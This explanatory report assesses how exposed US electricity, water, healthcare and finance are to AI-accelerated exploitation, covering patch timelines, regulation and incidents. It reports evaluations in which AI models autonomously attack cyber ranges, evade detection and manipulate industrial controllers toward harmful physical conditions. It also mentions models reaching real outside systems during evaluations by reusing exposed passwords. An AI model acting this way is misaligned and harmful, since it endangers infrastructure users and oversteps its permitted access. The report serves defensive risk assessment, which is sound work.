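# How exposed electricity, water, healthcare and finance are to AI-accelerated exploitation

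## What makes a critical infrastructure sector exposed to faster exploitation?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm a country's safety, health or economy. The US government divides it into 16 sectors, which cover electricity, water, healthcare and finance. These services run on computers with flaws, and criminals and foreign governments have exploited such flaws for decades. Attackers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order told federal agencies to call all AI "super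 intelligence".

The same improvement in attackers' tools will do more damage to some organizations than to others. A bank that patches its software every week is better prepared than a village waterworks with one part-time technician.

### From a flaw to an attack

A small town's water utility uses information technology (IT), such as office computers, to handle email, customer records and bills. It also uses operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. At the pumping station, for example, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the water level in a tank and starts a pump when the level drops.

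Suppose a fault in the PLC's software lets anyone who can reach the PLC over a network change its settings without a password. This fault is a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses the vulnerability. A patch is the manufacturer's corrected software.

Reaching the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that run physical equipment used to be the hard part of an attack, because operational technology (OT) was separate from office networks and the internet. Water utilities have since connected their OT to these networks so that staff can run widely scattered pumps from one place, but the connections also give online intruders a path to the equipment, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Government Accountability Office (GAO) testimony to Congress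 (Hinchman, 2026). Power companies have made similar connections. Manufacturers left security protections out of early control systems because the systems worked in isolation, according to GAO's *Electricity Grid Cybersecurity* (2021).

An attacker can exploit a vulnerability at several points between its discovery and the installation of a patch. A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the manufacturer, which writes a patch and then publishes it with a notice of the flaw, a step called disclosure. A utility then has to see the notice, work out whether it owns the affected model, test the patch, choose a time when the pump can stop, and install the patch.

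An attacker who finds a flaw before researchers do can exploit it while no fix exists. After disclosure, attackers can study the notice and the patch to learn what is still vulnerable at every site that has not installed the patch. Some equipment never gets a patch because its maker has stopped supporting it or gone out of business, and it stays vulnerable until the operator replaces it or blocks attackers' access to it.

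Time to exploit (E) is the number of days from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. An operator that installs the patch P days after disclosure is exposed to a working attack for P − E days, if that number is positive. Suppose, for illustration, that AI cuts E from 30 days to 3. An operator that patches in 14 days used to finish 16 days before the first attack, but is now exposed for 11 days. An operator that takes a year was already exposed for 335 days, and is now exposed for 362. Faster exploits therefore make the most difference to operators that patch reasonably well, because they lose protection that slow patchers already lacked.

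According to the Idaho National Laboratory brief *Navigating U.S. Standards and Regulation for Digital Energy Systems* (2026), the Chinese state-linked group Volt Typhoon entered a municipal electric utility in 2023 through a firewall vulnerability that a contractor had failed to patch, and stayed for more than 300 days before the FBI alerted the utility. With that much time, the intruders did not need a faster exploit.

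### Speed, skill and scale

"AI-accelerated exploitation" therefore has to cover skill and scale as well as speed. AI can shorten the time an attacker needs to find a vulnerability and write an exploit (the speed effect), let people with less expertise carry out attacks that once required a specialist (the skill effect), and let one group work on many targets at once (the scale effect).

The FBI described attackers who automate several phases of an intrusion, from scouting a network to removing its data, deciding quickly and rapidly changing requests that fail. This is evidence of speed and scale in real attacks, but it doesn't show how skilled the attackers were. Skill may matter most in operational technology (OT). GAO noted in 2021 that attacks on industrial control systems can demand an unusual degree of knowledge, partly because the equipment often runs software that ordinary IT staff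 have never encountered. That unfamiliarity has been a crude defence, and it weakens if an attacker can ask a model to explain the system.

Each effect should therefore threaten a different kind of operator: speed threatens those that rely on prompt patching, skill those that rely on obscure equipment, and scale those that have escaped attention because they are small and numerous. This hypothesis needs to be tested against the evidence on each of the four sectors.

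### How the four sectors are built

The US electricity grid has three parts: power plants, high-voltage transmission lines that carry electricity over long distances, and local distribution lines that deliver it to homes and most businesses. In 2005 Congress directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to regulate the reliability of the first two, including their cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026). FERC oversees the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that writes and enforces mandatory cyber standards, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation per day. The standards generally cover transmission equipment at 100 kilovolts and above and power plants with a combined capacity of at least 75 megavolt-amperes. About 1,673 US entities had to comply with them as of June 2025, according to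 FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026).

Federal standards mostly don't cover local electricity distribution. State commissions supervise investor-owned companies, local governments supervise municipal utilities, and members supervise rural co-operatives. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) puts the share of physical grid assets under the federal standards at roughly 10 to 20%, based on a 2014 estimate that nobody has publicly updated. That percentage overstates the gap, because it counts pieces of equipment and the standards apply to the large plants and lines whose failure would spread furthest.

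Coverage is also uneven within the federal standards, where most computer systems are rated "low impact" and face fewer requirements. In March 2026 FERC approved further controls for these systems, including checks on remote users and detection of malicious traffic, because a coordinated attack on many of them could do much more harm than any one system's rating suggests. FERC's argument describes the scale effect, though it does not depend on AI. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association, has acknowledged that the grid is changing faster than NERC's standards.

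Water is far more fragmented. The number of US public water systems is nearly 144,000 in the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), 152,000 in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, and over 153,000, plus 16,500 wastewater systems, in Hinchman's testimony. These counts are high because the legal definition includes any system that pipes water to at least 15 connections or regularly serves at least 25 people. The number of community systems, about 49,500, is more informative. These systems serve the same homes all year and supply more than 324 million people, but 81% of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. The country has only about 3,300 electric utilities, according to NAWC's *Americas Water Challenges* (2023). The contrast is real, though NAWC represents private water companies and uses it to argue for mergers.

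The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees water security with much weaker powers than FERC has. Community water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their computers, prepare an emergency plan, and certify to EPA every five years that they have done so. These steps are voluntary for smaller systems. EPA announced in 2024 that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated the basic requirements. In 2023 it ordered states to check the cybersecurity of OT during routine inspections, but it withdrew the order that October after a legal challenge. Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that many utilities, especially smaller ones, lack the staff and money to do better unless required to.

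The roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States use both kinds of computing. Their office systems hold patient records, schedules and bills, and are often on networks connected to infusion pumps, patient monitors and scanners, which are computers used directly on patients. A hospital cannot freely alter these devices, because the manufacturer controls the software and a faulty update could injure someone. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces rules on how hospitals protect electronic patient records. To police device makers, hospitals depend on the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews the security of new devices before sale.

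Finance runs almost entirely on IT. The country has more than 4,000 insured banks, and card networks and clearing systems move payments among them. Federal and state examiners inspect banks' security, so oversight of finance is closer to that of the grid than to that of water. The sector's distinctive weakness is that many smaller banks rent the software that keeps their customers' accounts from a handful of suppliers, so one vulnerability at a supplier can affect hundreds of institutions whose own defences are sound. Federal banking agencies can examine some of these suppliers for that reason.

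Much like the rules for the American grid, Britain's Network and Information Systems regulations, in force since 2018, apply only to the most critical operators. The energy ministry and the energy regulator Ofgem jointly enforce them for electricity and downstream gas. Unlike the United States, Britain has set a deadline for the rest of the system. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy sector cyber security strategy* (2026) commits the government and its partners to a baseline of cyber resilience across the whole system by the end of 2030. Part of the wider reform depended on a bill that was still awaiting Royal Assent when the strategy was published in May.

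The four sectors make a useful comparison because they differ in ways that should affect their exposure. Power and water systems move physical things, finance moves records, and hospitals do both. Finance and the bulk grid face regular outside scrutiny, while small water systems face almost none. Other sectors are targets too. Criminals regularly extort manufacturers, and *Testimony of Michael Ball* (Ball, 2025), a statement to Congress by the head of the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, recounts how the Chinese state group Salt Typhoon broke into nine US telecommunications companies' networks in late 2024. Telecoms also matter to the other sectors. For example, the communications equipment that carries grid commands between secured sites is exempt from NERC's cyber standards.

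### Four things that make a sector easier to hit

Patchability is whether a fix exists and how quickly and safely an operator can install it. It sets P in the race described above. A bank can often patch a server overnight, whereas a utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Hinchman reported that ageing OT in the water sector is often incompatible with modern security measures, and that replacing it may cost more than poorer water systems can raise. Where no patch is possible, the operator needs a compensating control, such as isolating the machine, to block or limit the attack.

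An asset inventory is an operator's record of its devices and software, their versions and their connections. Without one, a disclosure notice is of little use because nobody can tell whether it applies. The worst case is a device that is internet-exposed (reachable directly from the public internet) without the operator's knowledge. An attacker who can examine many networks with little effort may find the device before the operator does.

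Some protocols, the rules machines use to exchange messages, do not verify who sent a command, so a device will carry out any command in the right format. An intruder who has reached the network then needs no further exploit, and patching the software of a programmable logic controller (PLC) may change nothing. The operator must keep intruders away from the controller, mainly through segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in in one part cannot spread freely to others.

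Incident history shows which weaknesses attackers have actually used and helps avoid ranking sectors by speculation. It is also the easiest criterion to misread, because the records are incomplete. National reporting rules for cyber incidents were still under development in May 2026, so the full number of attacks on water systems is unknown, as Hinchman acknowledged. Volt Typhoon's long presence in a small utility caused no blackout, so a record of blackouts alone would have missed it.

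### Exposure and consequence

All four criteria describe exposure, or how easily attackers can hit a sector. Consequence, or how bad a successful attack would be, is separate, and sectors often rank differently on the two. Expected harm is roughly the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the damage it would do, and AI mainly affects the chance.

On this record, water is an easier target than electricity, but an attack on the grid could spread further. Attackers targeted more than 100 US water utilities in July 2026 alone, according to the federal cyber-defence agency, as reported in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026 that no cyberattack had yet caused a power outage in the United States, though two physical attacks in December 2022 cut power to tens of thousands of customers.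 It also notes that local grids join a transmission network that crosses state lines, so an attack on transmission could affect several states. Water systems mostly stand alone, so a failure stays within one community, though that community can number millions.

System size also matters within the water sector. Small systems make up 81% of community water systems but serve only 7% of the people, while the largest, fewer than one in ten, serve 84%. An attacker who attacks small utilities at random will therefore reach few households. Some large systems are vulnerable too. In 2024 EPA's inspector general assessed 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 of them, which together supply about 26.6 million users. These figures don't show how much an attacker could have done with those flaws. For local electricity distribution, GAO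 judged in 2021 that the scale of potential impacts was not well understood.

The scale effect can increase the severity of damage as well as its likelihood. One town that loses its control system can run its pumps by hand and call in a contractor, but if a hundred towns lose theirs in the same week, they may all need the same contractors. The harm also spreads to other sectors, because hospitals need water to care for patients and power plants need it for steam and cooling. Counting only a utility's own customers would therefore understate the harm its failure could cause.

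## What has AI changed about exploitation so far?

Researchers test an AI model's hacking ability by letting it attack an isolated network. Incident reports show how real attackers have used AI, but only in attacks that someone noticed. By December 2026, AI had shown much more advanced hacking ability in tests than in reported incidents. Models could break into a hardened test network without human help, while real attackers were mostly using AI to exploit weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

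### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The model starts with access to part of the network and has to complete 32 linked steps to take over the rest. AISI estimates this would take people 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site and requires a seven-step attack on its control system.

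AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Each model got further when it could use more computing, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount of progress. An attacker with a bigger budget can therefore get further with the same model.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, made by the US company Anthropic, became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It did not finish Cooling Tower, but this is weak evidence about industrial attacks because the model got stuck in the part of the range that imitates ordinary office computing.

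In May AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Some of the public argument about whether Mythos Preview deserved its reputation arose because two versions shared that name. Epoch AI pointed out in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* that several early comparisons used the older version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5.

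These ranges are easier than many real targets. They have no defenders and lack the usual security tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. That uncertainty matters a great deal for a large bank with staff watching its network around the clock, but less for a village waterworks, which has no such staff and so more closely resembles the ranges.

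AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. Its staff measure or estimate how long a human expert needs to solve each of a set of self-contained hacking problems, then work out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 their estimate was 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The exact rate is uncertain, because only six of the problems take an expert eight hours or more and both models solve nearly all of them. AISI would need longer problems to find the models' limits.

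AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt. The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that called on organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

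AISI tested the models without their safeguards against hacking requests, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. For now, attackers have to get around those safeguards or use open-weight models, which anyone can download. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months.

The range results are mainly evidence of a skill effect, since a person who could not carry out the 32 steps can now direct a model that can. They also suggest a scale effect, because one person can start many runs at once, although AISI tested networks one at a time. They are weaker evidence on speed, because AISI scored the models on the steps they completed and the computing they used, and did not set out to measure whether they could act faster than defenders.

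### Attacks on real software

Tests on real products are different because nobody knows in advance whether an exploitable flaw exists. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' offensive abilities, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 tasks involving current software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 63% of the tasks that Irregular rated easy, up from 14% for Sol, and 39% of those it rated hard, up from 17%. Neither model solved any task rated elite, the top category.

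GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker who can reach the server over a network run commands on it. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for the products.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, succeeding on 52% of the tasks that required it, compared with 51%. Every other ability that Irregular measured had improved, most by a wide margin. An organisation that monitors its network may therefore still catch an attack that would have beaten its other defences, provided somebody is there to respond to the alarm.

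OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a more alarming assessment of the same model, rating it Critical for cybersecurity, a level the company had never before assigned to a model. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write exploits for them without a person guiding each step. In tests led by human experts, the model broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

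This seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that the model's success "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", though the two companies may define "hardened" differently. The disagreement matters for the best-defended parts of finance and the bulk grid, but much less for a controller that was designed for an isolated network and has few protections of its own, because such a device is far easier to attack than a modern browser.

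When ten experts at the security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview, the model was strongest at reading source code and missed 42% fewer flaws than an earlier Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Yet it did worse without access to a running system than without the source code, even where the flaw was entirely in the code. Many flaws also come from how an operator has set up and connected a product. If this result holds for industrial equipment, a manufacturer gains little by keeping its code secret when attackers can reach the device itself.

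### From network access to physical effects

An intruder who controls a utility's network still has to make equipment do something harmful, which used to require an engineer's knowledge of the particular plant. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, models that can run programs and act on the results, could do it without that knowledge.

The researchers connected four commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs) to a computer that simulated four physical processes involving tanks and heating, so nothing could break. Each agent received a controller's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal. It had 100 actions and an hour to find out which protocol the controller used, how the controller's program worked and which of its stored values governed the process. A run counted as a success only if the harmful condition lasted for 30 consecutive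 seconds, which the researchers judged from their own record of the process rather than the agent's account.

Five models each attacked all 16 combinations of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. Agents succeeded in 75 runs (31%), and at least one attack succeeded against every combination. Success rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Successful runs (of 48) | Combinations with at least one success (of 16) | Combinations with three successes in three runs |
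|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Most failures happened either very early or very late. In 98 runs the agent never read any data from the controller, and 96 of them involved the same two controllers, whose interfaces most of the models could not work out. In 62 other runs the agent changed a value that governed the process but could not keep up the harmful condition, often because the controller's own logic and protections counteracted the change. Of the 142 runs in which an agent read data, 141 also changed some, but the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to such changes, which a careful operator would not do.

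Two further experiments tested how much the agents' unfamiliarity with the equipment had protected it. When the researchers replaced the four different interfaces with a single common one, the agent changed a relevant value in all 60 runs, compared with 57% on the real controllers. When they gave agents more detailed readings from the process, the share of these changes that led to lasting harm rose from 44% to 64%. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe unfamiliar protocols as "eroding friction" and advise operators not to count on them for protection.

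This is the clearest evidence so far of a skill effect in operational technology (OT). In under an hour, agents worked out for themselves much of the unusual knowledge that GAO had said such attacks could require. But the 31% success rate in the laboratory is a poor estimate of the chance of a successful attack on a real waterworks. The agents started with a network connection to the controller, so they did not have to break in, and no operator was present to notice a rising tank and switch off the pump by hand. The study did not examine damage to equipment or effects across a whole plant. The rate may also understate what the newest models can do, since all five models tested predate GPT-6 Astra.

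### What real attackers have done

On 19 August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts for exploiting Siemens industrial controllers (PLCs) at American sites. The agencies said the attackers disguised the scripts as monitoring software and looked for controllers that were exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. The attackers relied on known vulnerabilities and on passwords that operators had never set or changed. The agencies listed critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities as the most targeted sectors. Healthcare and finance are not on the list. Finance's absence is unsurprising because banks own little equipment of this kind.

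The agencies assessed that the attackers were probably carrying out long-term reconnaissance to improve their methods and prepare to disrupt operations later. They said equipment damage and service interruptions were possible, but did not report that either had happened. They also warned that the targeting extended beyond Siemens PLCs, and that some owners might not know their controllers were exposed, because a contractor had set up the remote access.

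The agencies said that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to write working exploits for industrial systems. They did not name the attackers, though, so outsiders cannot tell whether novices are now doing specialists' work or specialists are working faster. This matters for forecasting because a fall in the skill required would add new attackers, while a saving in time would make existing ones more productive. It is also hard to establish AI's part in an attack afterwards. For example, investigators only suspect that AI wrote a wiper, a program that destroys data, that attackers used in Poland.

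The evidence on automation is firmer. The FBI issued notices about largely automated campaigns on 13 November and 5 December. The December notice described quick changes to failed requests, which show how automation adds speed and scale. An automated intruder that meets an unexpected error can try variations immediately, without stopping to think as a human would, and can do so on many networks in parallel.

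On 24 November, Britain's NCSC also reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, affecting organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had combined software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and let attackers run more of them. The agency, whose own post is titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

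The rise in exploitation appeared quite suddenly in public statements. On 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, officials launching the NCSC's annual report said that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC dated a marked rise to September.

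Both statements could be true if attackers were switching to AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway, so that AI-assisted attacks grew faster than the total. Incident reports also arrive late, so some of the autumn's attacks may have come to light only in November. A few weeks of reports from one agency cannot establish a trend, and the NCSC did not quantify its "marked rise".

### How quickly do attackers use a new flaw?

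Time to exploit should be the most direct measure of AI's effect on the speed of exploitation. Mandiant, an incident-response company that Google owns, tracks it by averaging the time between a patch's release and the first known attack, across the flaws that attackers exploited in a given period. The average was 63 days for 2018–2019, 32 days for 2021–2022 and five days for 2023, according to Mandiant's *How Low Can You Go?* (2024). An operator that took two weeks to install each patch would have finished before the average first attack in 2021–2022 but nine days after it in 2023.

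Mandiant counts from the patch's release, which usually but not always coincides with disclosure. It includes only flaws that attackers went on to use, a small minority of those that makers disclose, so the average does not show how soon a typical flaw becomes dangerous. The first known attack may also come some time after the actual first one. Much of what investigators see is ordinary information technology (IT), such as servers and firewalls, so the figures are a better guide to banks and hospitals' office systems than to pump controllers.

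AI cannot explain most of this fall. The average had already dropped to five days by April 2024, when, AISI found, the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks. Attackers must have achieved that mainly through better organisation and more effort, so some of the fast exploits since then may not be due to AI either.

Newer models could still shorten the time further. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 serious flaws in a widely used browser component, all made public recently enough that the model was unlikely to have seen exploits for them in training. It turned the flaws into working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while generating far less text, and it also found two previously unknown flaws. Browser components are well documented and security researchers study them constantly, so the result may not carry over to obscure industrial products. It does suggest that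 an attacker with such a model would need little time or expertise to exploit a flaw in common office software once the flaw is public.

AI can also widen the gap by giving operators more to patch. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. These patches improve security for anyone who installs them, but they also give operators more updates to assess and test. An operator with few staff may therefore take longer to patch while attackers need fewer days to exploit a flaw.

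### Does AI only speed up the use of old weaknesses?

Sceptics argue that AI has added nothing fundamental and merely lets attackers exploit long-standing weaknesses more quickly. For real attacks, this is largely correct so far. The August advisory describes known flaws and neglected passwords, and the NCSC found nothing novel in the autumn attacks. Even advanced models often use simple methods. When models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases they did so by means such as reusing exposed passwords.

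The sceptical view no longer holds in the laboratory. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited unreported flaws in products that millions of people use, and it found its own route through Zero Energy. Attackers may be slow to follow because safeguards block them or because easy methods still work. An attacker has no reason to spend money searching for a new flaw in a controller that still has its factory password. If defenders remove the easy routes, or open-weight models catch up, criminals may start to look for unknown flaws as well. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) reports that the NCSC, in its annual review, expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals. In *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 press release, the agency also forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

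Even if AI only speeds up the use of old weaknesses, that is serious for operators that have many of them. A waterworks whose old controller was safe mainly because few people knew how to attack it can lose that protection without anyone discovering a new flaw.

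## How fast can each sector repair a known flaw?

Attackers who use AI have so far relied mostly on flaws that manufacturers had already disclosed and on neglected passwords. An operator can change a password in minutes, but a patch can take months to install. The four sectors face delays at different steps between a patch's release and its installation.

### Measured patch times

Most measurements use a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, kept by CISA, the US cyber-defence agency. It had about 1,500 entries in February 2026. Operators have more reason to fix these flaws than any others, so they usually take longer to patch ordinary ones.

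The credit-rating agency Moody's, in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), studied about 9,500 organisations that it rates. An affiliated company scanned their networks from the internet for two years and recorded when each flaw appeared and when it was no longer visible. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) measured how long organisations took to fix a flaw completely. The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion patching records for that report, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes what they show. *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), by the security company Tenable, compared industries on 17 flaws in equipment at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways.

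| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Days until half of the exploited flaws were no longer visible from outside | 87 (59 for flaws used in ransomware attacks, 107 for flaws not in the catalogue) |
| Verizon | Median days to fix an exploited flaw completely, 2025 | 43, up from 32 the year before |
| Verizon | Share of exploited flaws that organisations fixed completely, 2025 | 26%, down from 38% |
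| Abbasi | Share of cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, 2025 | 35%, up from 27% |
| Tenable | Average days to fix, by flaw and industry | From less than a week to more than 420 days |

These numbers differ partly because the sources start and stop timing at different points. Moody's can see only internet-facing equipment, and its scans covered about 35% of the catalogue. Qualys's records come from organisations that already use its software to track flaws, and these probably patch faster than most. All the figures also predate the attacks of autumn 2026. Moody's republished its 87-day median in October, but the data were from February, and the agency warned that patch times may have changed since (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

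In Qualys's records, the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days in 2025, even though the number of cases linked to the catalogue rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Verizon found that the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to patch than the year before. The number of fixes to apply kept growing in 2026, when Microsoft broke its own record for fixes in a monthly release three times in a row.

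A sector's median patch time may matter less than the flaws it leaves unpatched. Moody's found no clear relationship between a sector's average patching speed and how often attackers breached it, but sectors where more organisations had left an exploited flaw open for at least 45 days suffered more incidents. This is only a correlation, and organisations with large networks tend to have more long-unpatched flaws and more incidents. A causal link is still plausible, because an intruder needs only one unpatched machine.

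### Electricity: waiting for a safe moment

Operational technology (OT) is slow to patch because it controls physical processes while they are running. Moody's, drawing on US government guidance, explains that updates to such systems need extensive testing, have to wait for a maintenance window and can interrupt the process. Patching is easier in a control centre with a duplicate system, because staff can patch one copy while the other runs. Operators also often wait for the equipment maker to approve a patch for the underlying operating system, since otherwise they would be running an untested combination of software.

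A NERC rule sets a timetable for patching the larger parts of the grid. The operator must check at least once every 35 days whether new patches apply to its systems. It then has 35 days from the end of that check to install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in another way, according to Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026), a presentation by the body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas. An operator can therefore take about 70 days to install a patch released the day after a check without breaking the rule. If it chooses a plan instead, the flaw can remain longer. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) describes such a plan as a series of actions that reduce the risk from a flaw the operator cannot remove in time.

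Seventy days is long by the standard the US government now applies to itself. In June 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to patch some flaws within three days, and gave the rise of AI as a reason, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. Agencies decide which flaws are urgent by asking whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it would give them. The previous deadlines were about two weeks, according to the security company Automox. The order does not apply to utilities.

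NERC's rule has no such ranking. An article on Energy Central, a power industry website, argues that this takes staff away from more useful work, because operators must handle patches for nearly harmless flaws on the same timetable as patches for dangerous ones. AssurX (2026), which sells compliance software, says the standard containing the rule is NERC's most violated, but acknowledges that some of the violations may be missing paperwork rather than missing patches.

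NERC's *CIP-007-6* mostly leaves out local distribution, as do NERC's other standards. It also exempts any company whose systems all fall below the medium-impact rating, so a small municipal utility may have no federal patching deadline.

Evidence on how quickly power companies fix known flaws is mixed. Moody's places utilities among the sectors where fewer than a third of organisations had an exploited flaw open for 45 days or more in a typical month of 2025. But Tenable found that energy and utilities were among the three slowest industries to fix one firewall flaw. The government sector, which was among the three fastest, took an average of 116 days to fix it. Both studies covered equipment on the edge of the network or visible from outside, so neither shows how long a computer inside a substation goes unpatched.

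Patch speed may be the wrong measure for that equipment, because there is often no patch to install. Dragos, an industrial security company, found that 26% of the advisories it assessed in 2025 came without one (Tonkin, 2026, *2026 Electric OT Threat Trends and Defensive Priorities*). It judged that only 2% of the year's OT flaws needed immediate action, that operators could handle 71% through measures such as network monitoring and segmentation, and that 27% would probably never need attention.

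These judgements should reassure operators who cannot patch, but Dragos sells network monitoring, and it sorted the flaws partly by how attackers behave today. If AI makes it easy to write exploits for obscure equipment, some flaws in the lower groups could become worth attacking.

Operators also get little help when they cannot patch. For *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025), a team reviewed the nearly 1,400 flaws in CISA's catalogue. The researchers estimated that 65% affect software that could plausibly be present in OT, mostly ordinary products such as operating systems and browsers. Only two entries were industrial control software. Manufacturers published a specific measure that operators could take instead of patching for just 13% of the whole catalogue. The researchers derived their own measures for 198 of the flaws, most often network segmentation. They rated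 the likely effectiveness of these measures but did not test them on working equipment.

### Water: nobody to install it, or nothing to install

A water utility has the same physical constraints as a power company and far fewer people to work around them. At a system with a few hundred customers, the person who reads security notices may also test the water and repair the pipes. A contractor may have installed the controller years ago and kept the only copy of its settings. In that case the utility has to pay for a visit before anyone can check which software version the controller runs.

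Water utilities have no federal timetable for patching known flaws. Larger systems must certify a risk assessment every five years, but that requirement does not set a patching schedule as NERC's 35-day cycle does for electric utilities.

The equipment also outlives its manufacturer's support. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) gives 10 to 20 years as the typical life of operational technology (OT). Replacing an unsupported controller can require rewriting the program that runs the pumps, so a small utility has good reason to keep a working one even if it knows the risk.

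In *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) found that many industrial devices reachable from the internet were running built-in software with critical flaws that the makers had disclosed years earlier. They suspected the reason was that owners did not want to interrupt operations. The finding cannot be generalized to water utilities as a whole, because the sample covered many industries and countries, and an owner who leaves a controller open to the internet is probably less careful than average.

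Water has the weakest patching data of the four sectors. Moody's studied organisations with credit ratings, which leaves out village systems, and Tenable put energy and utilities into a single group. Neither gives a patch time for small waterworks.

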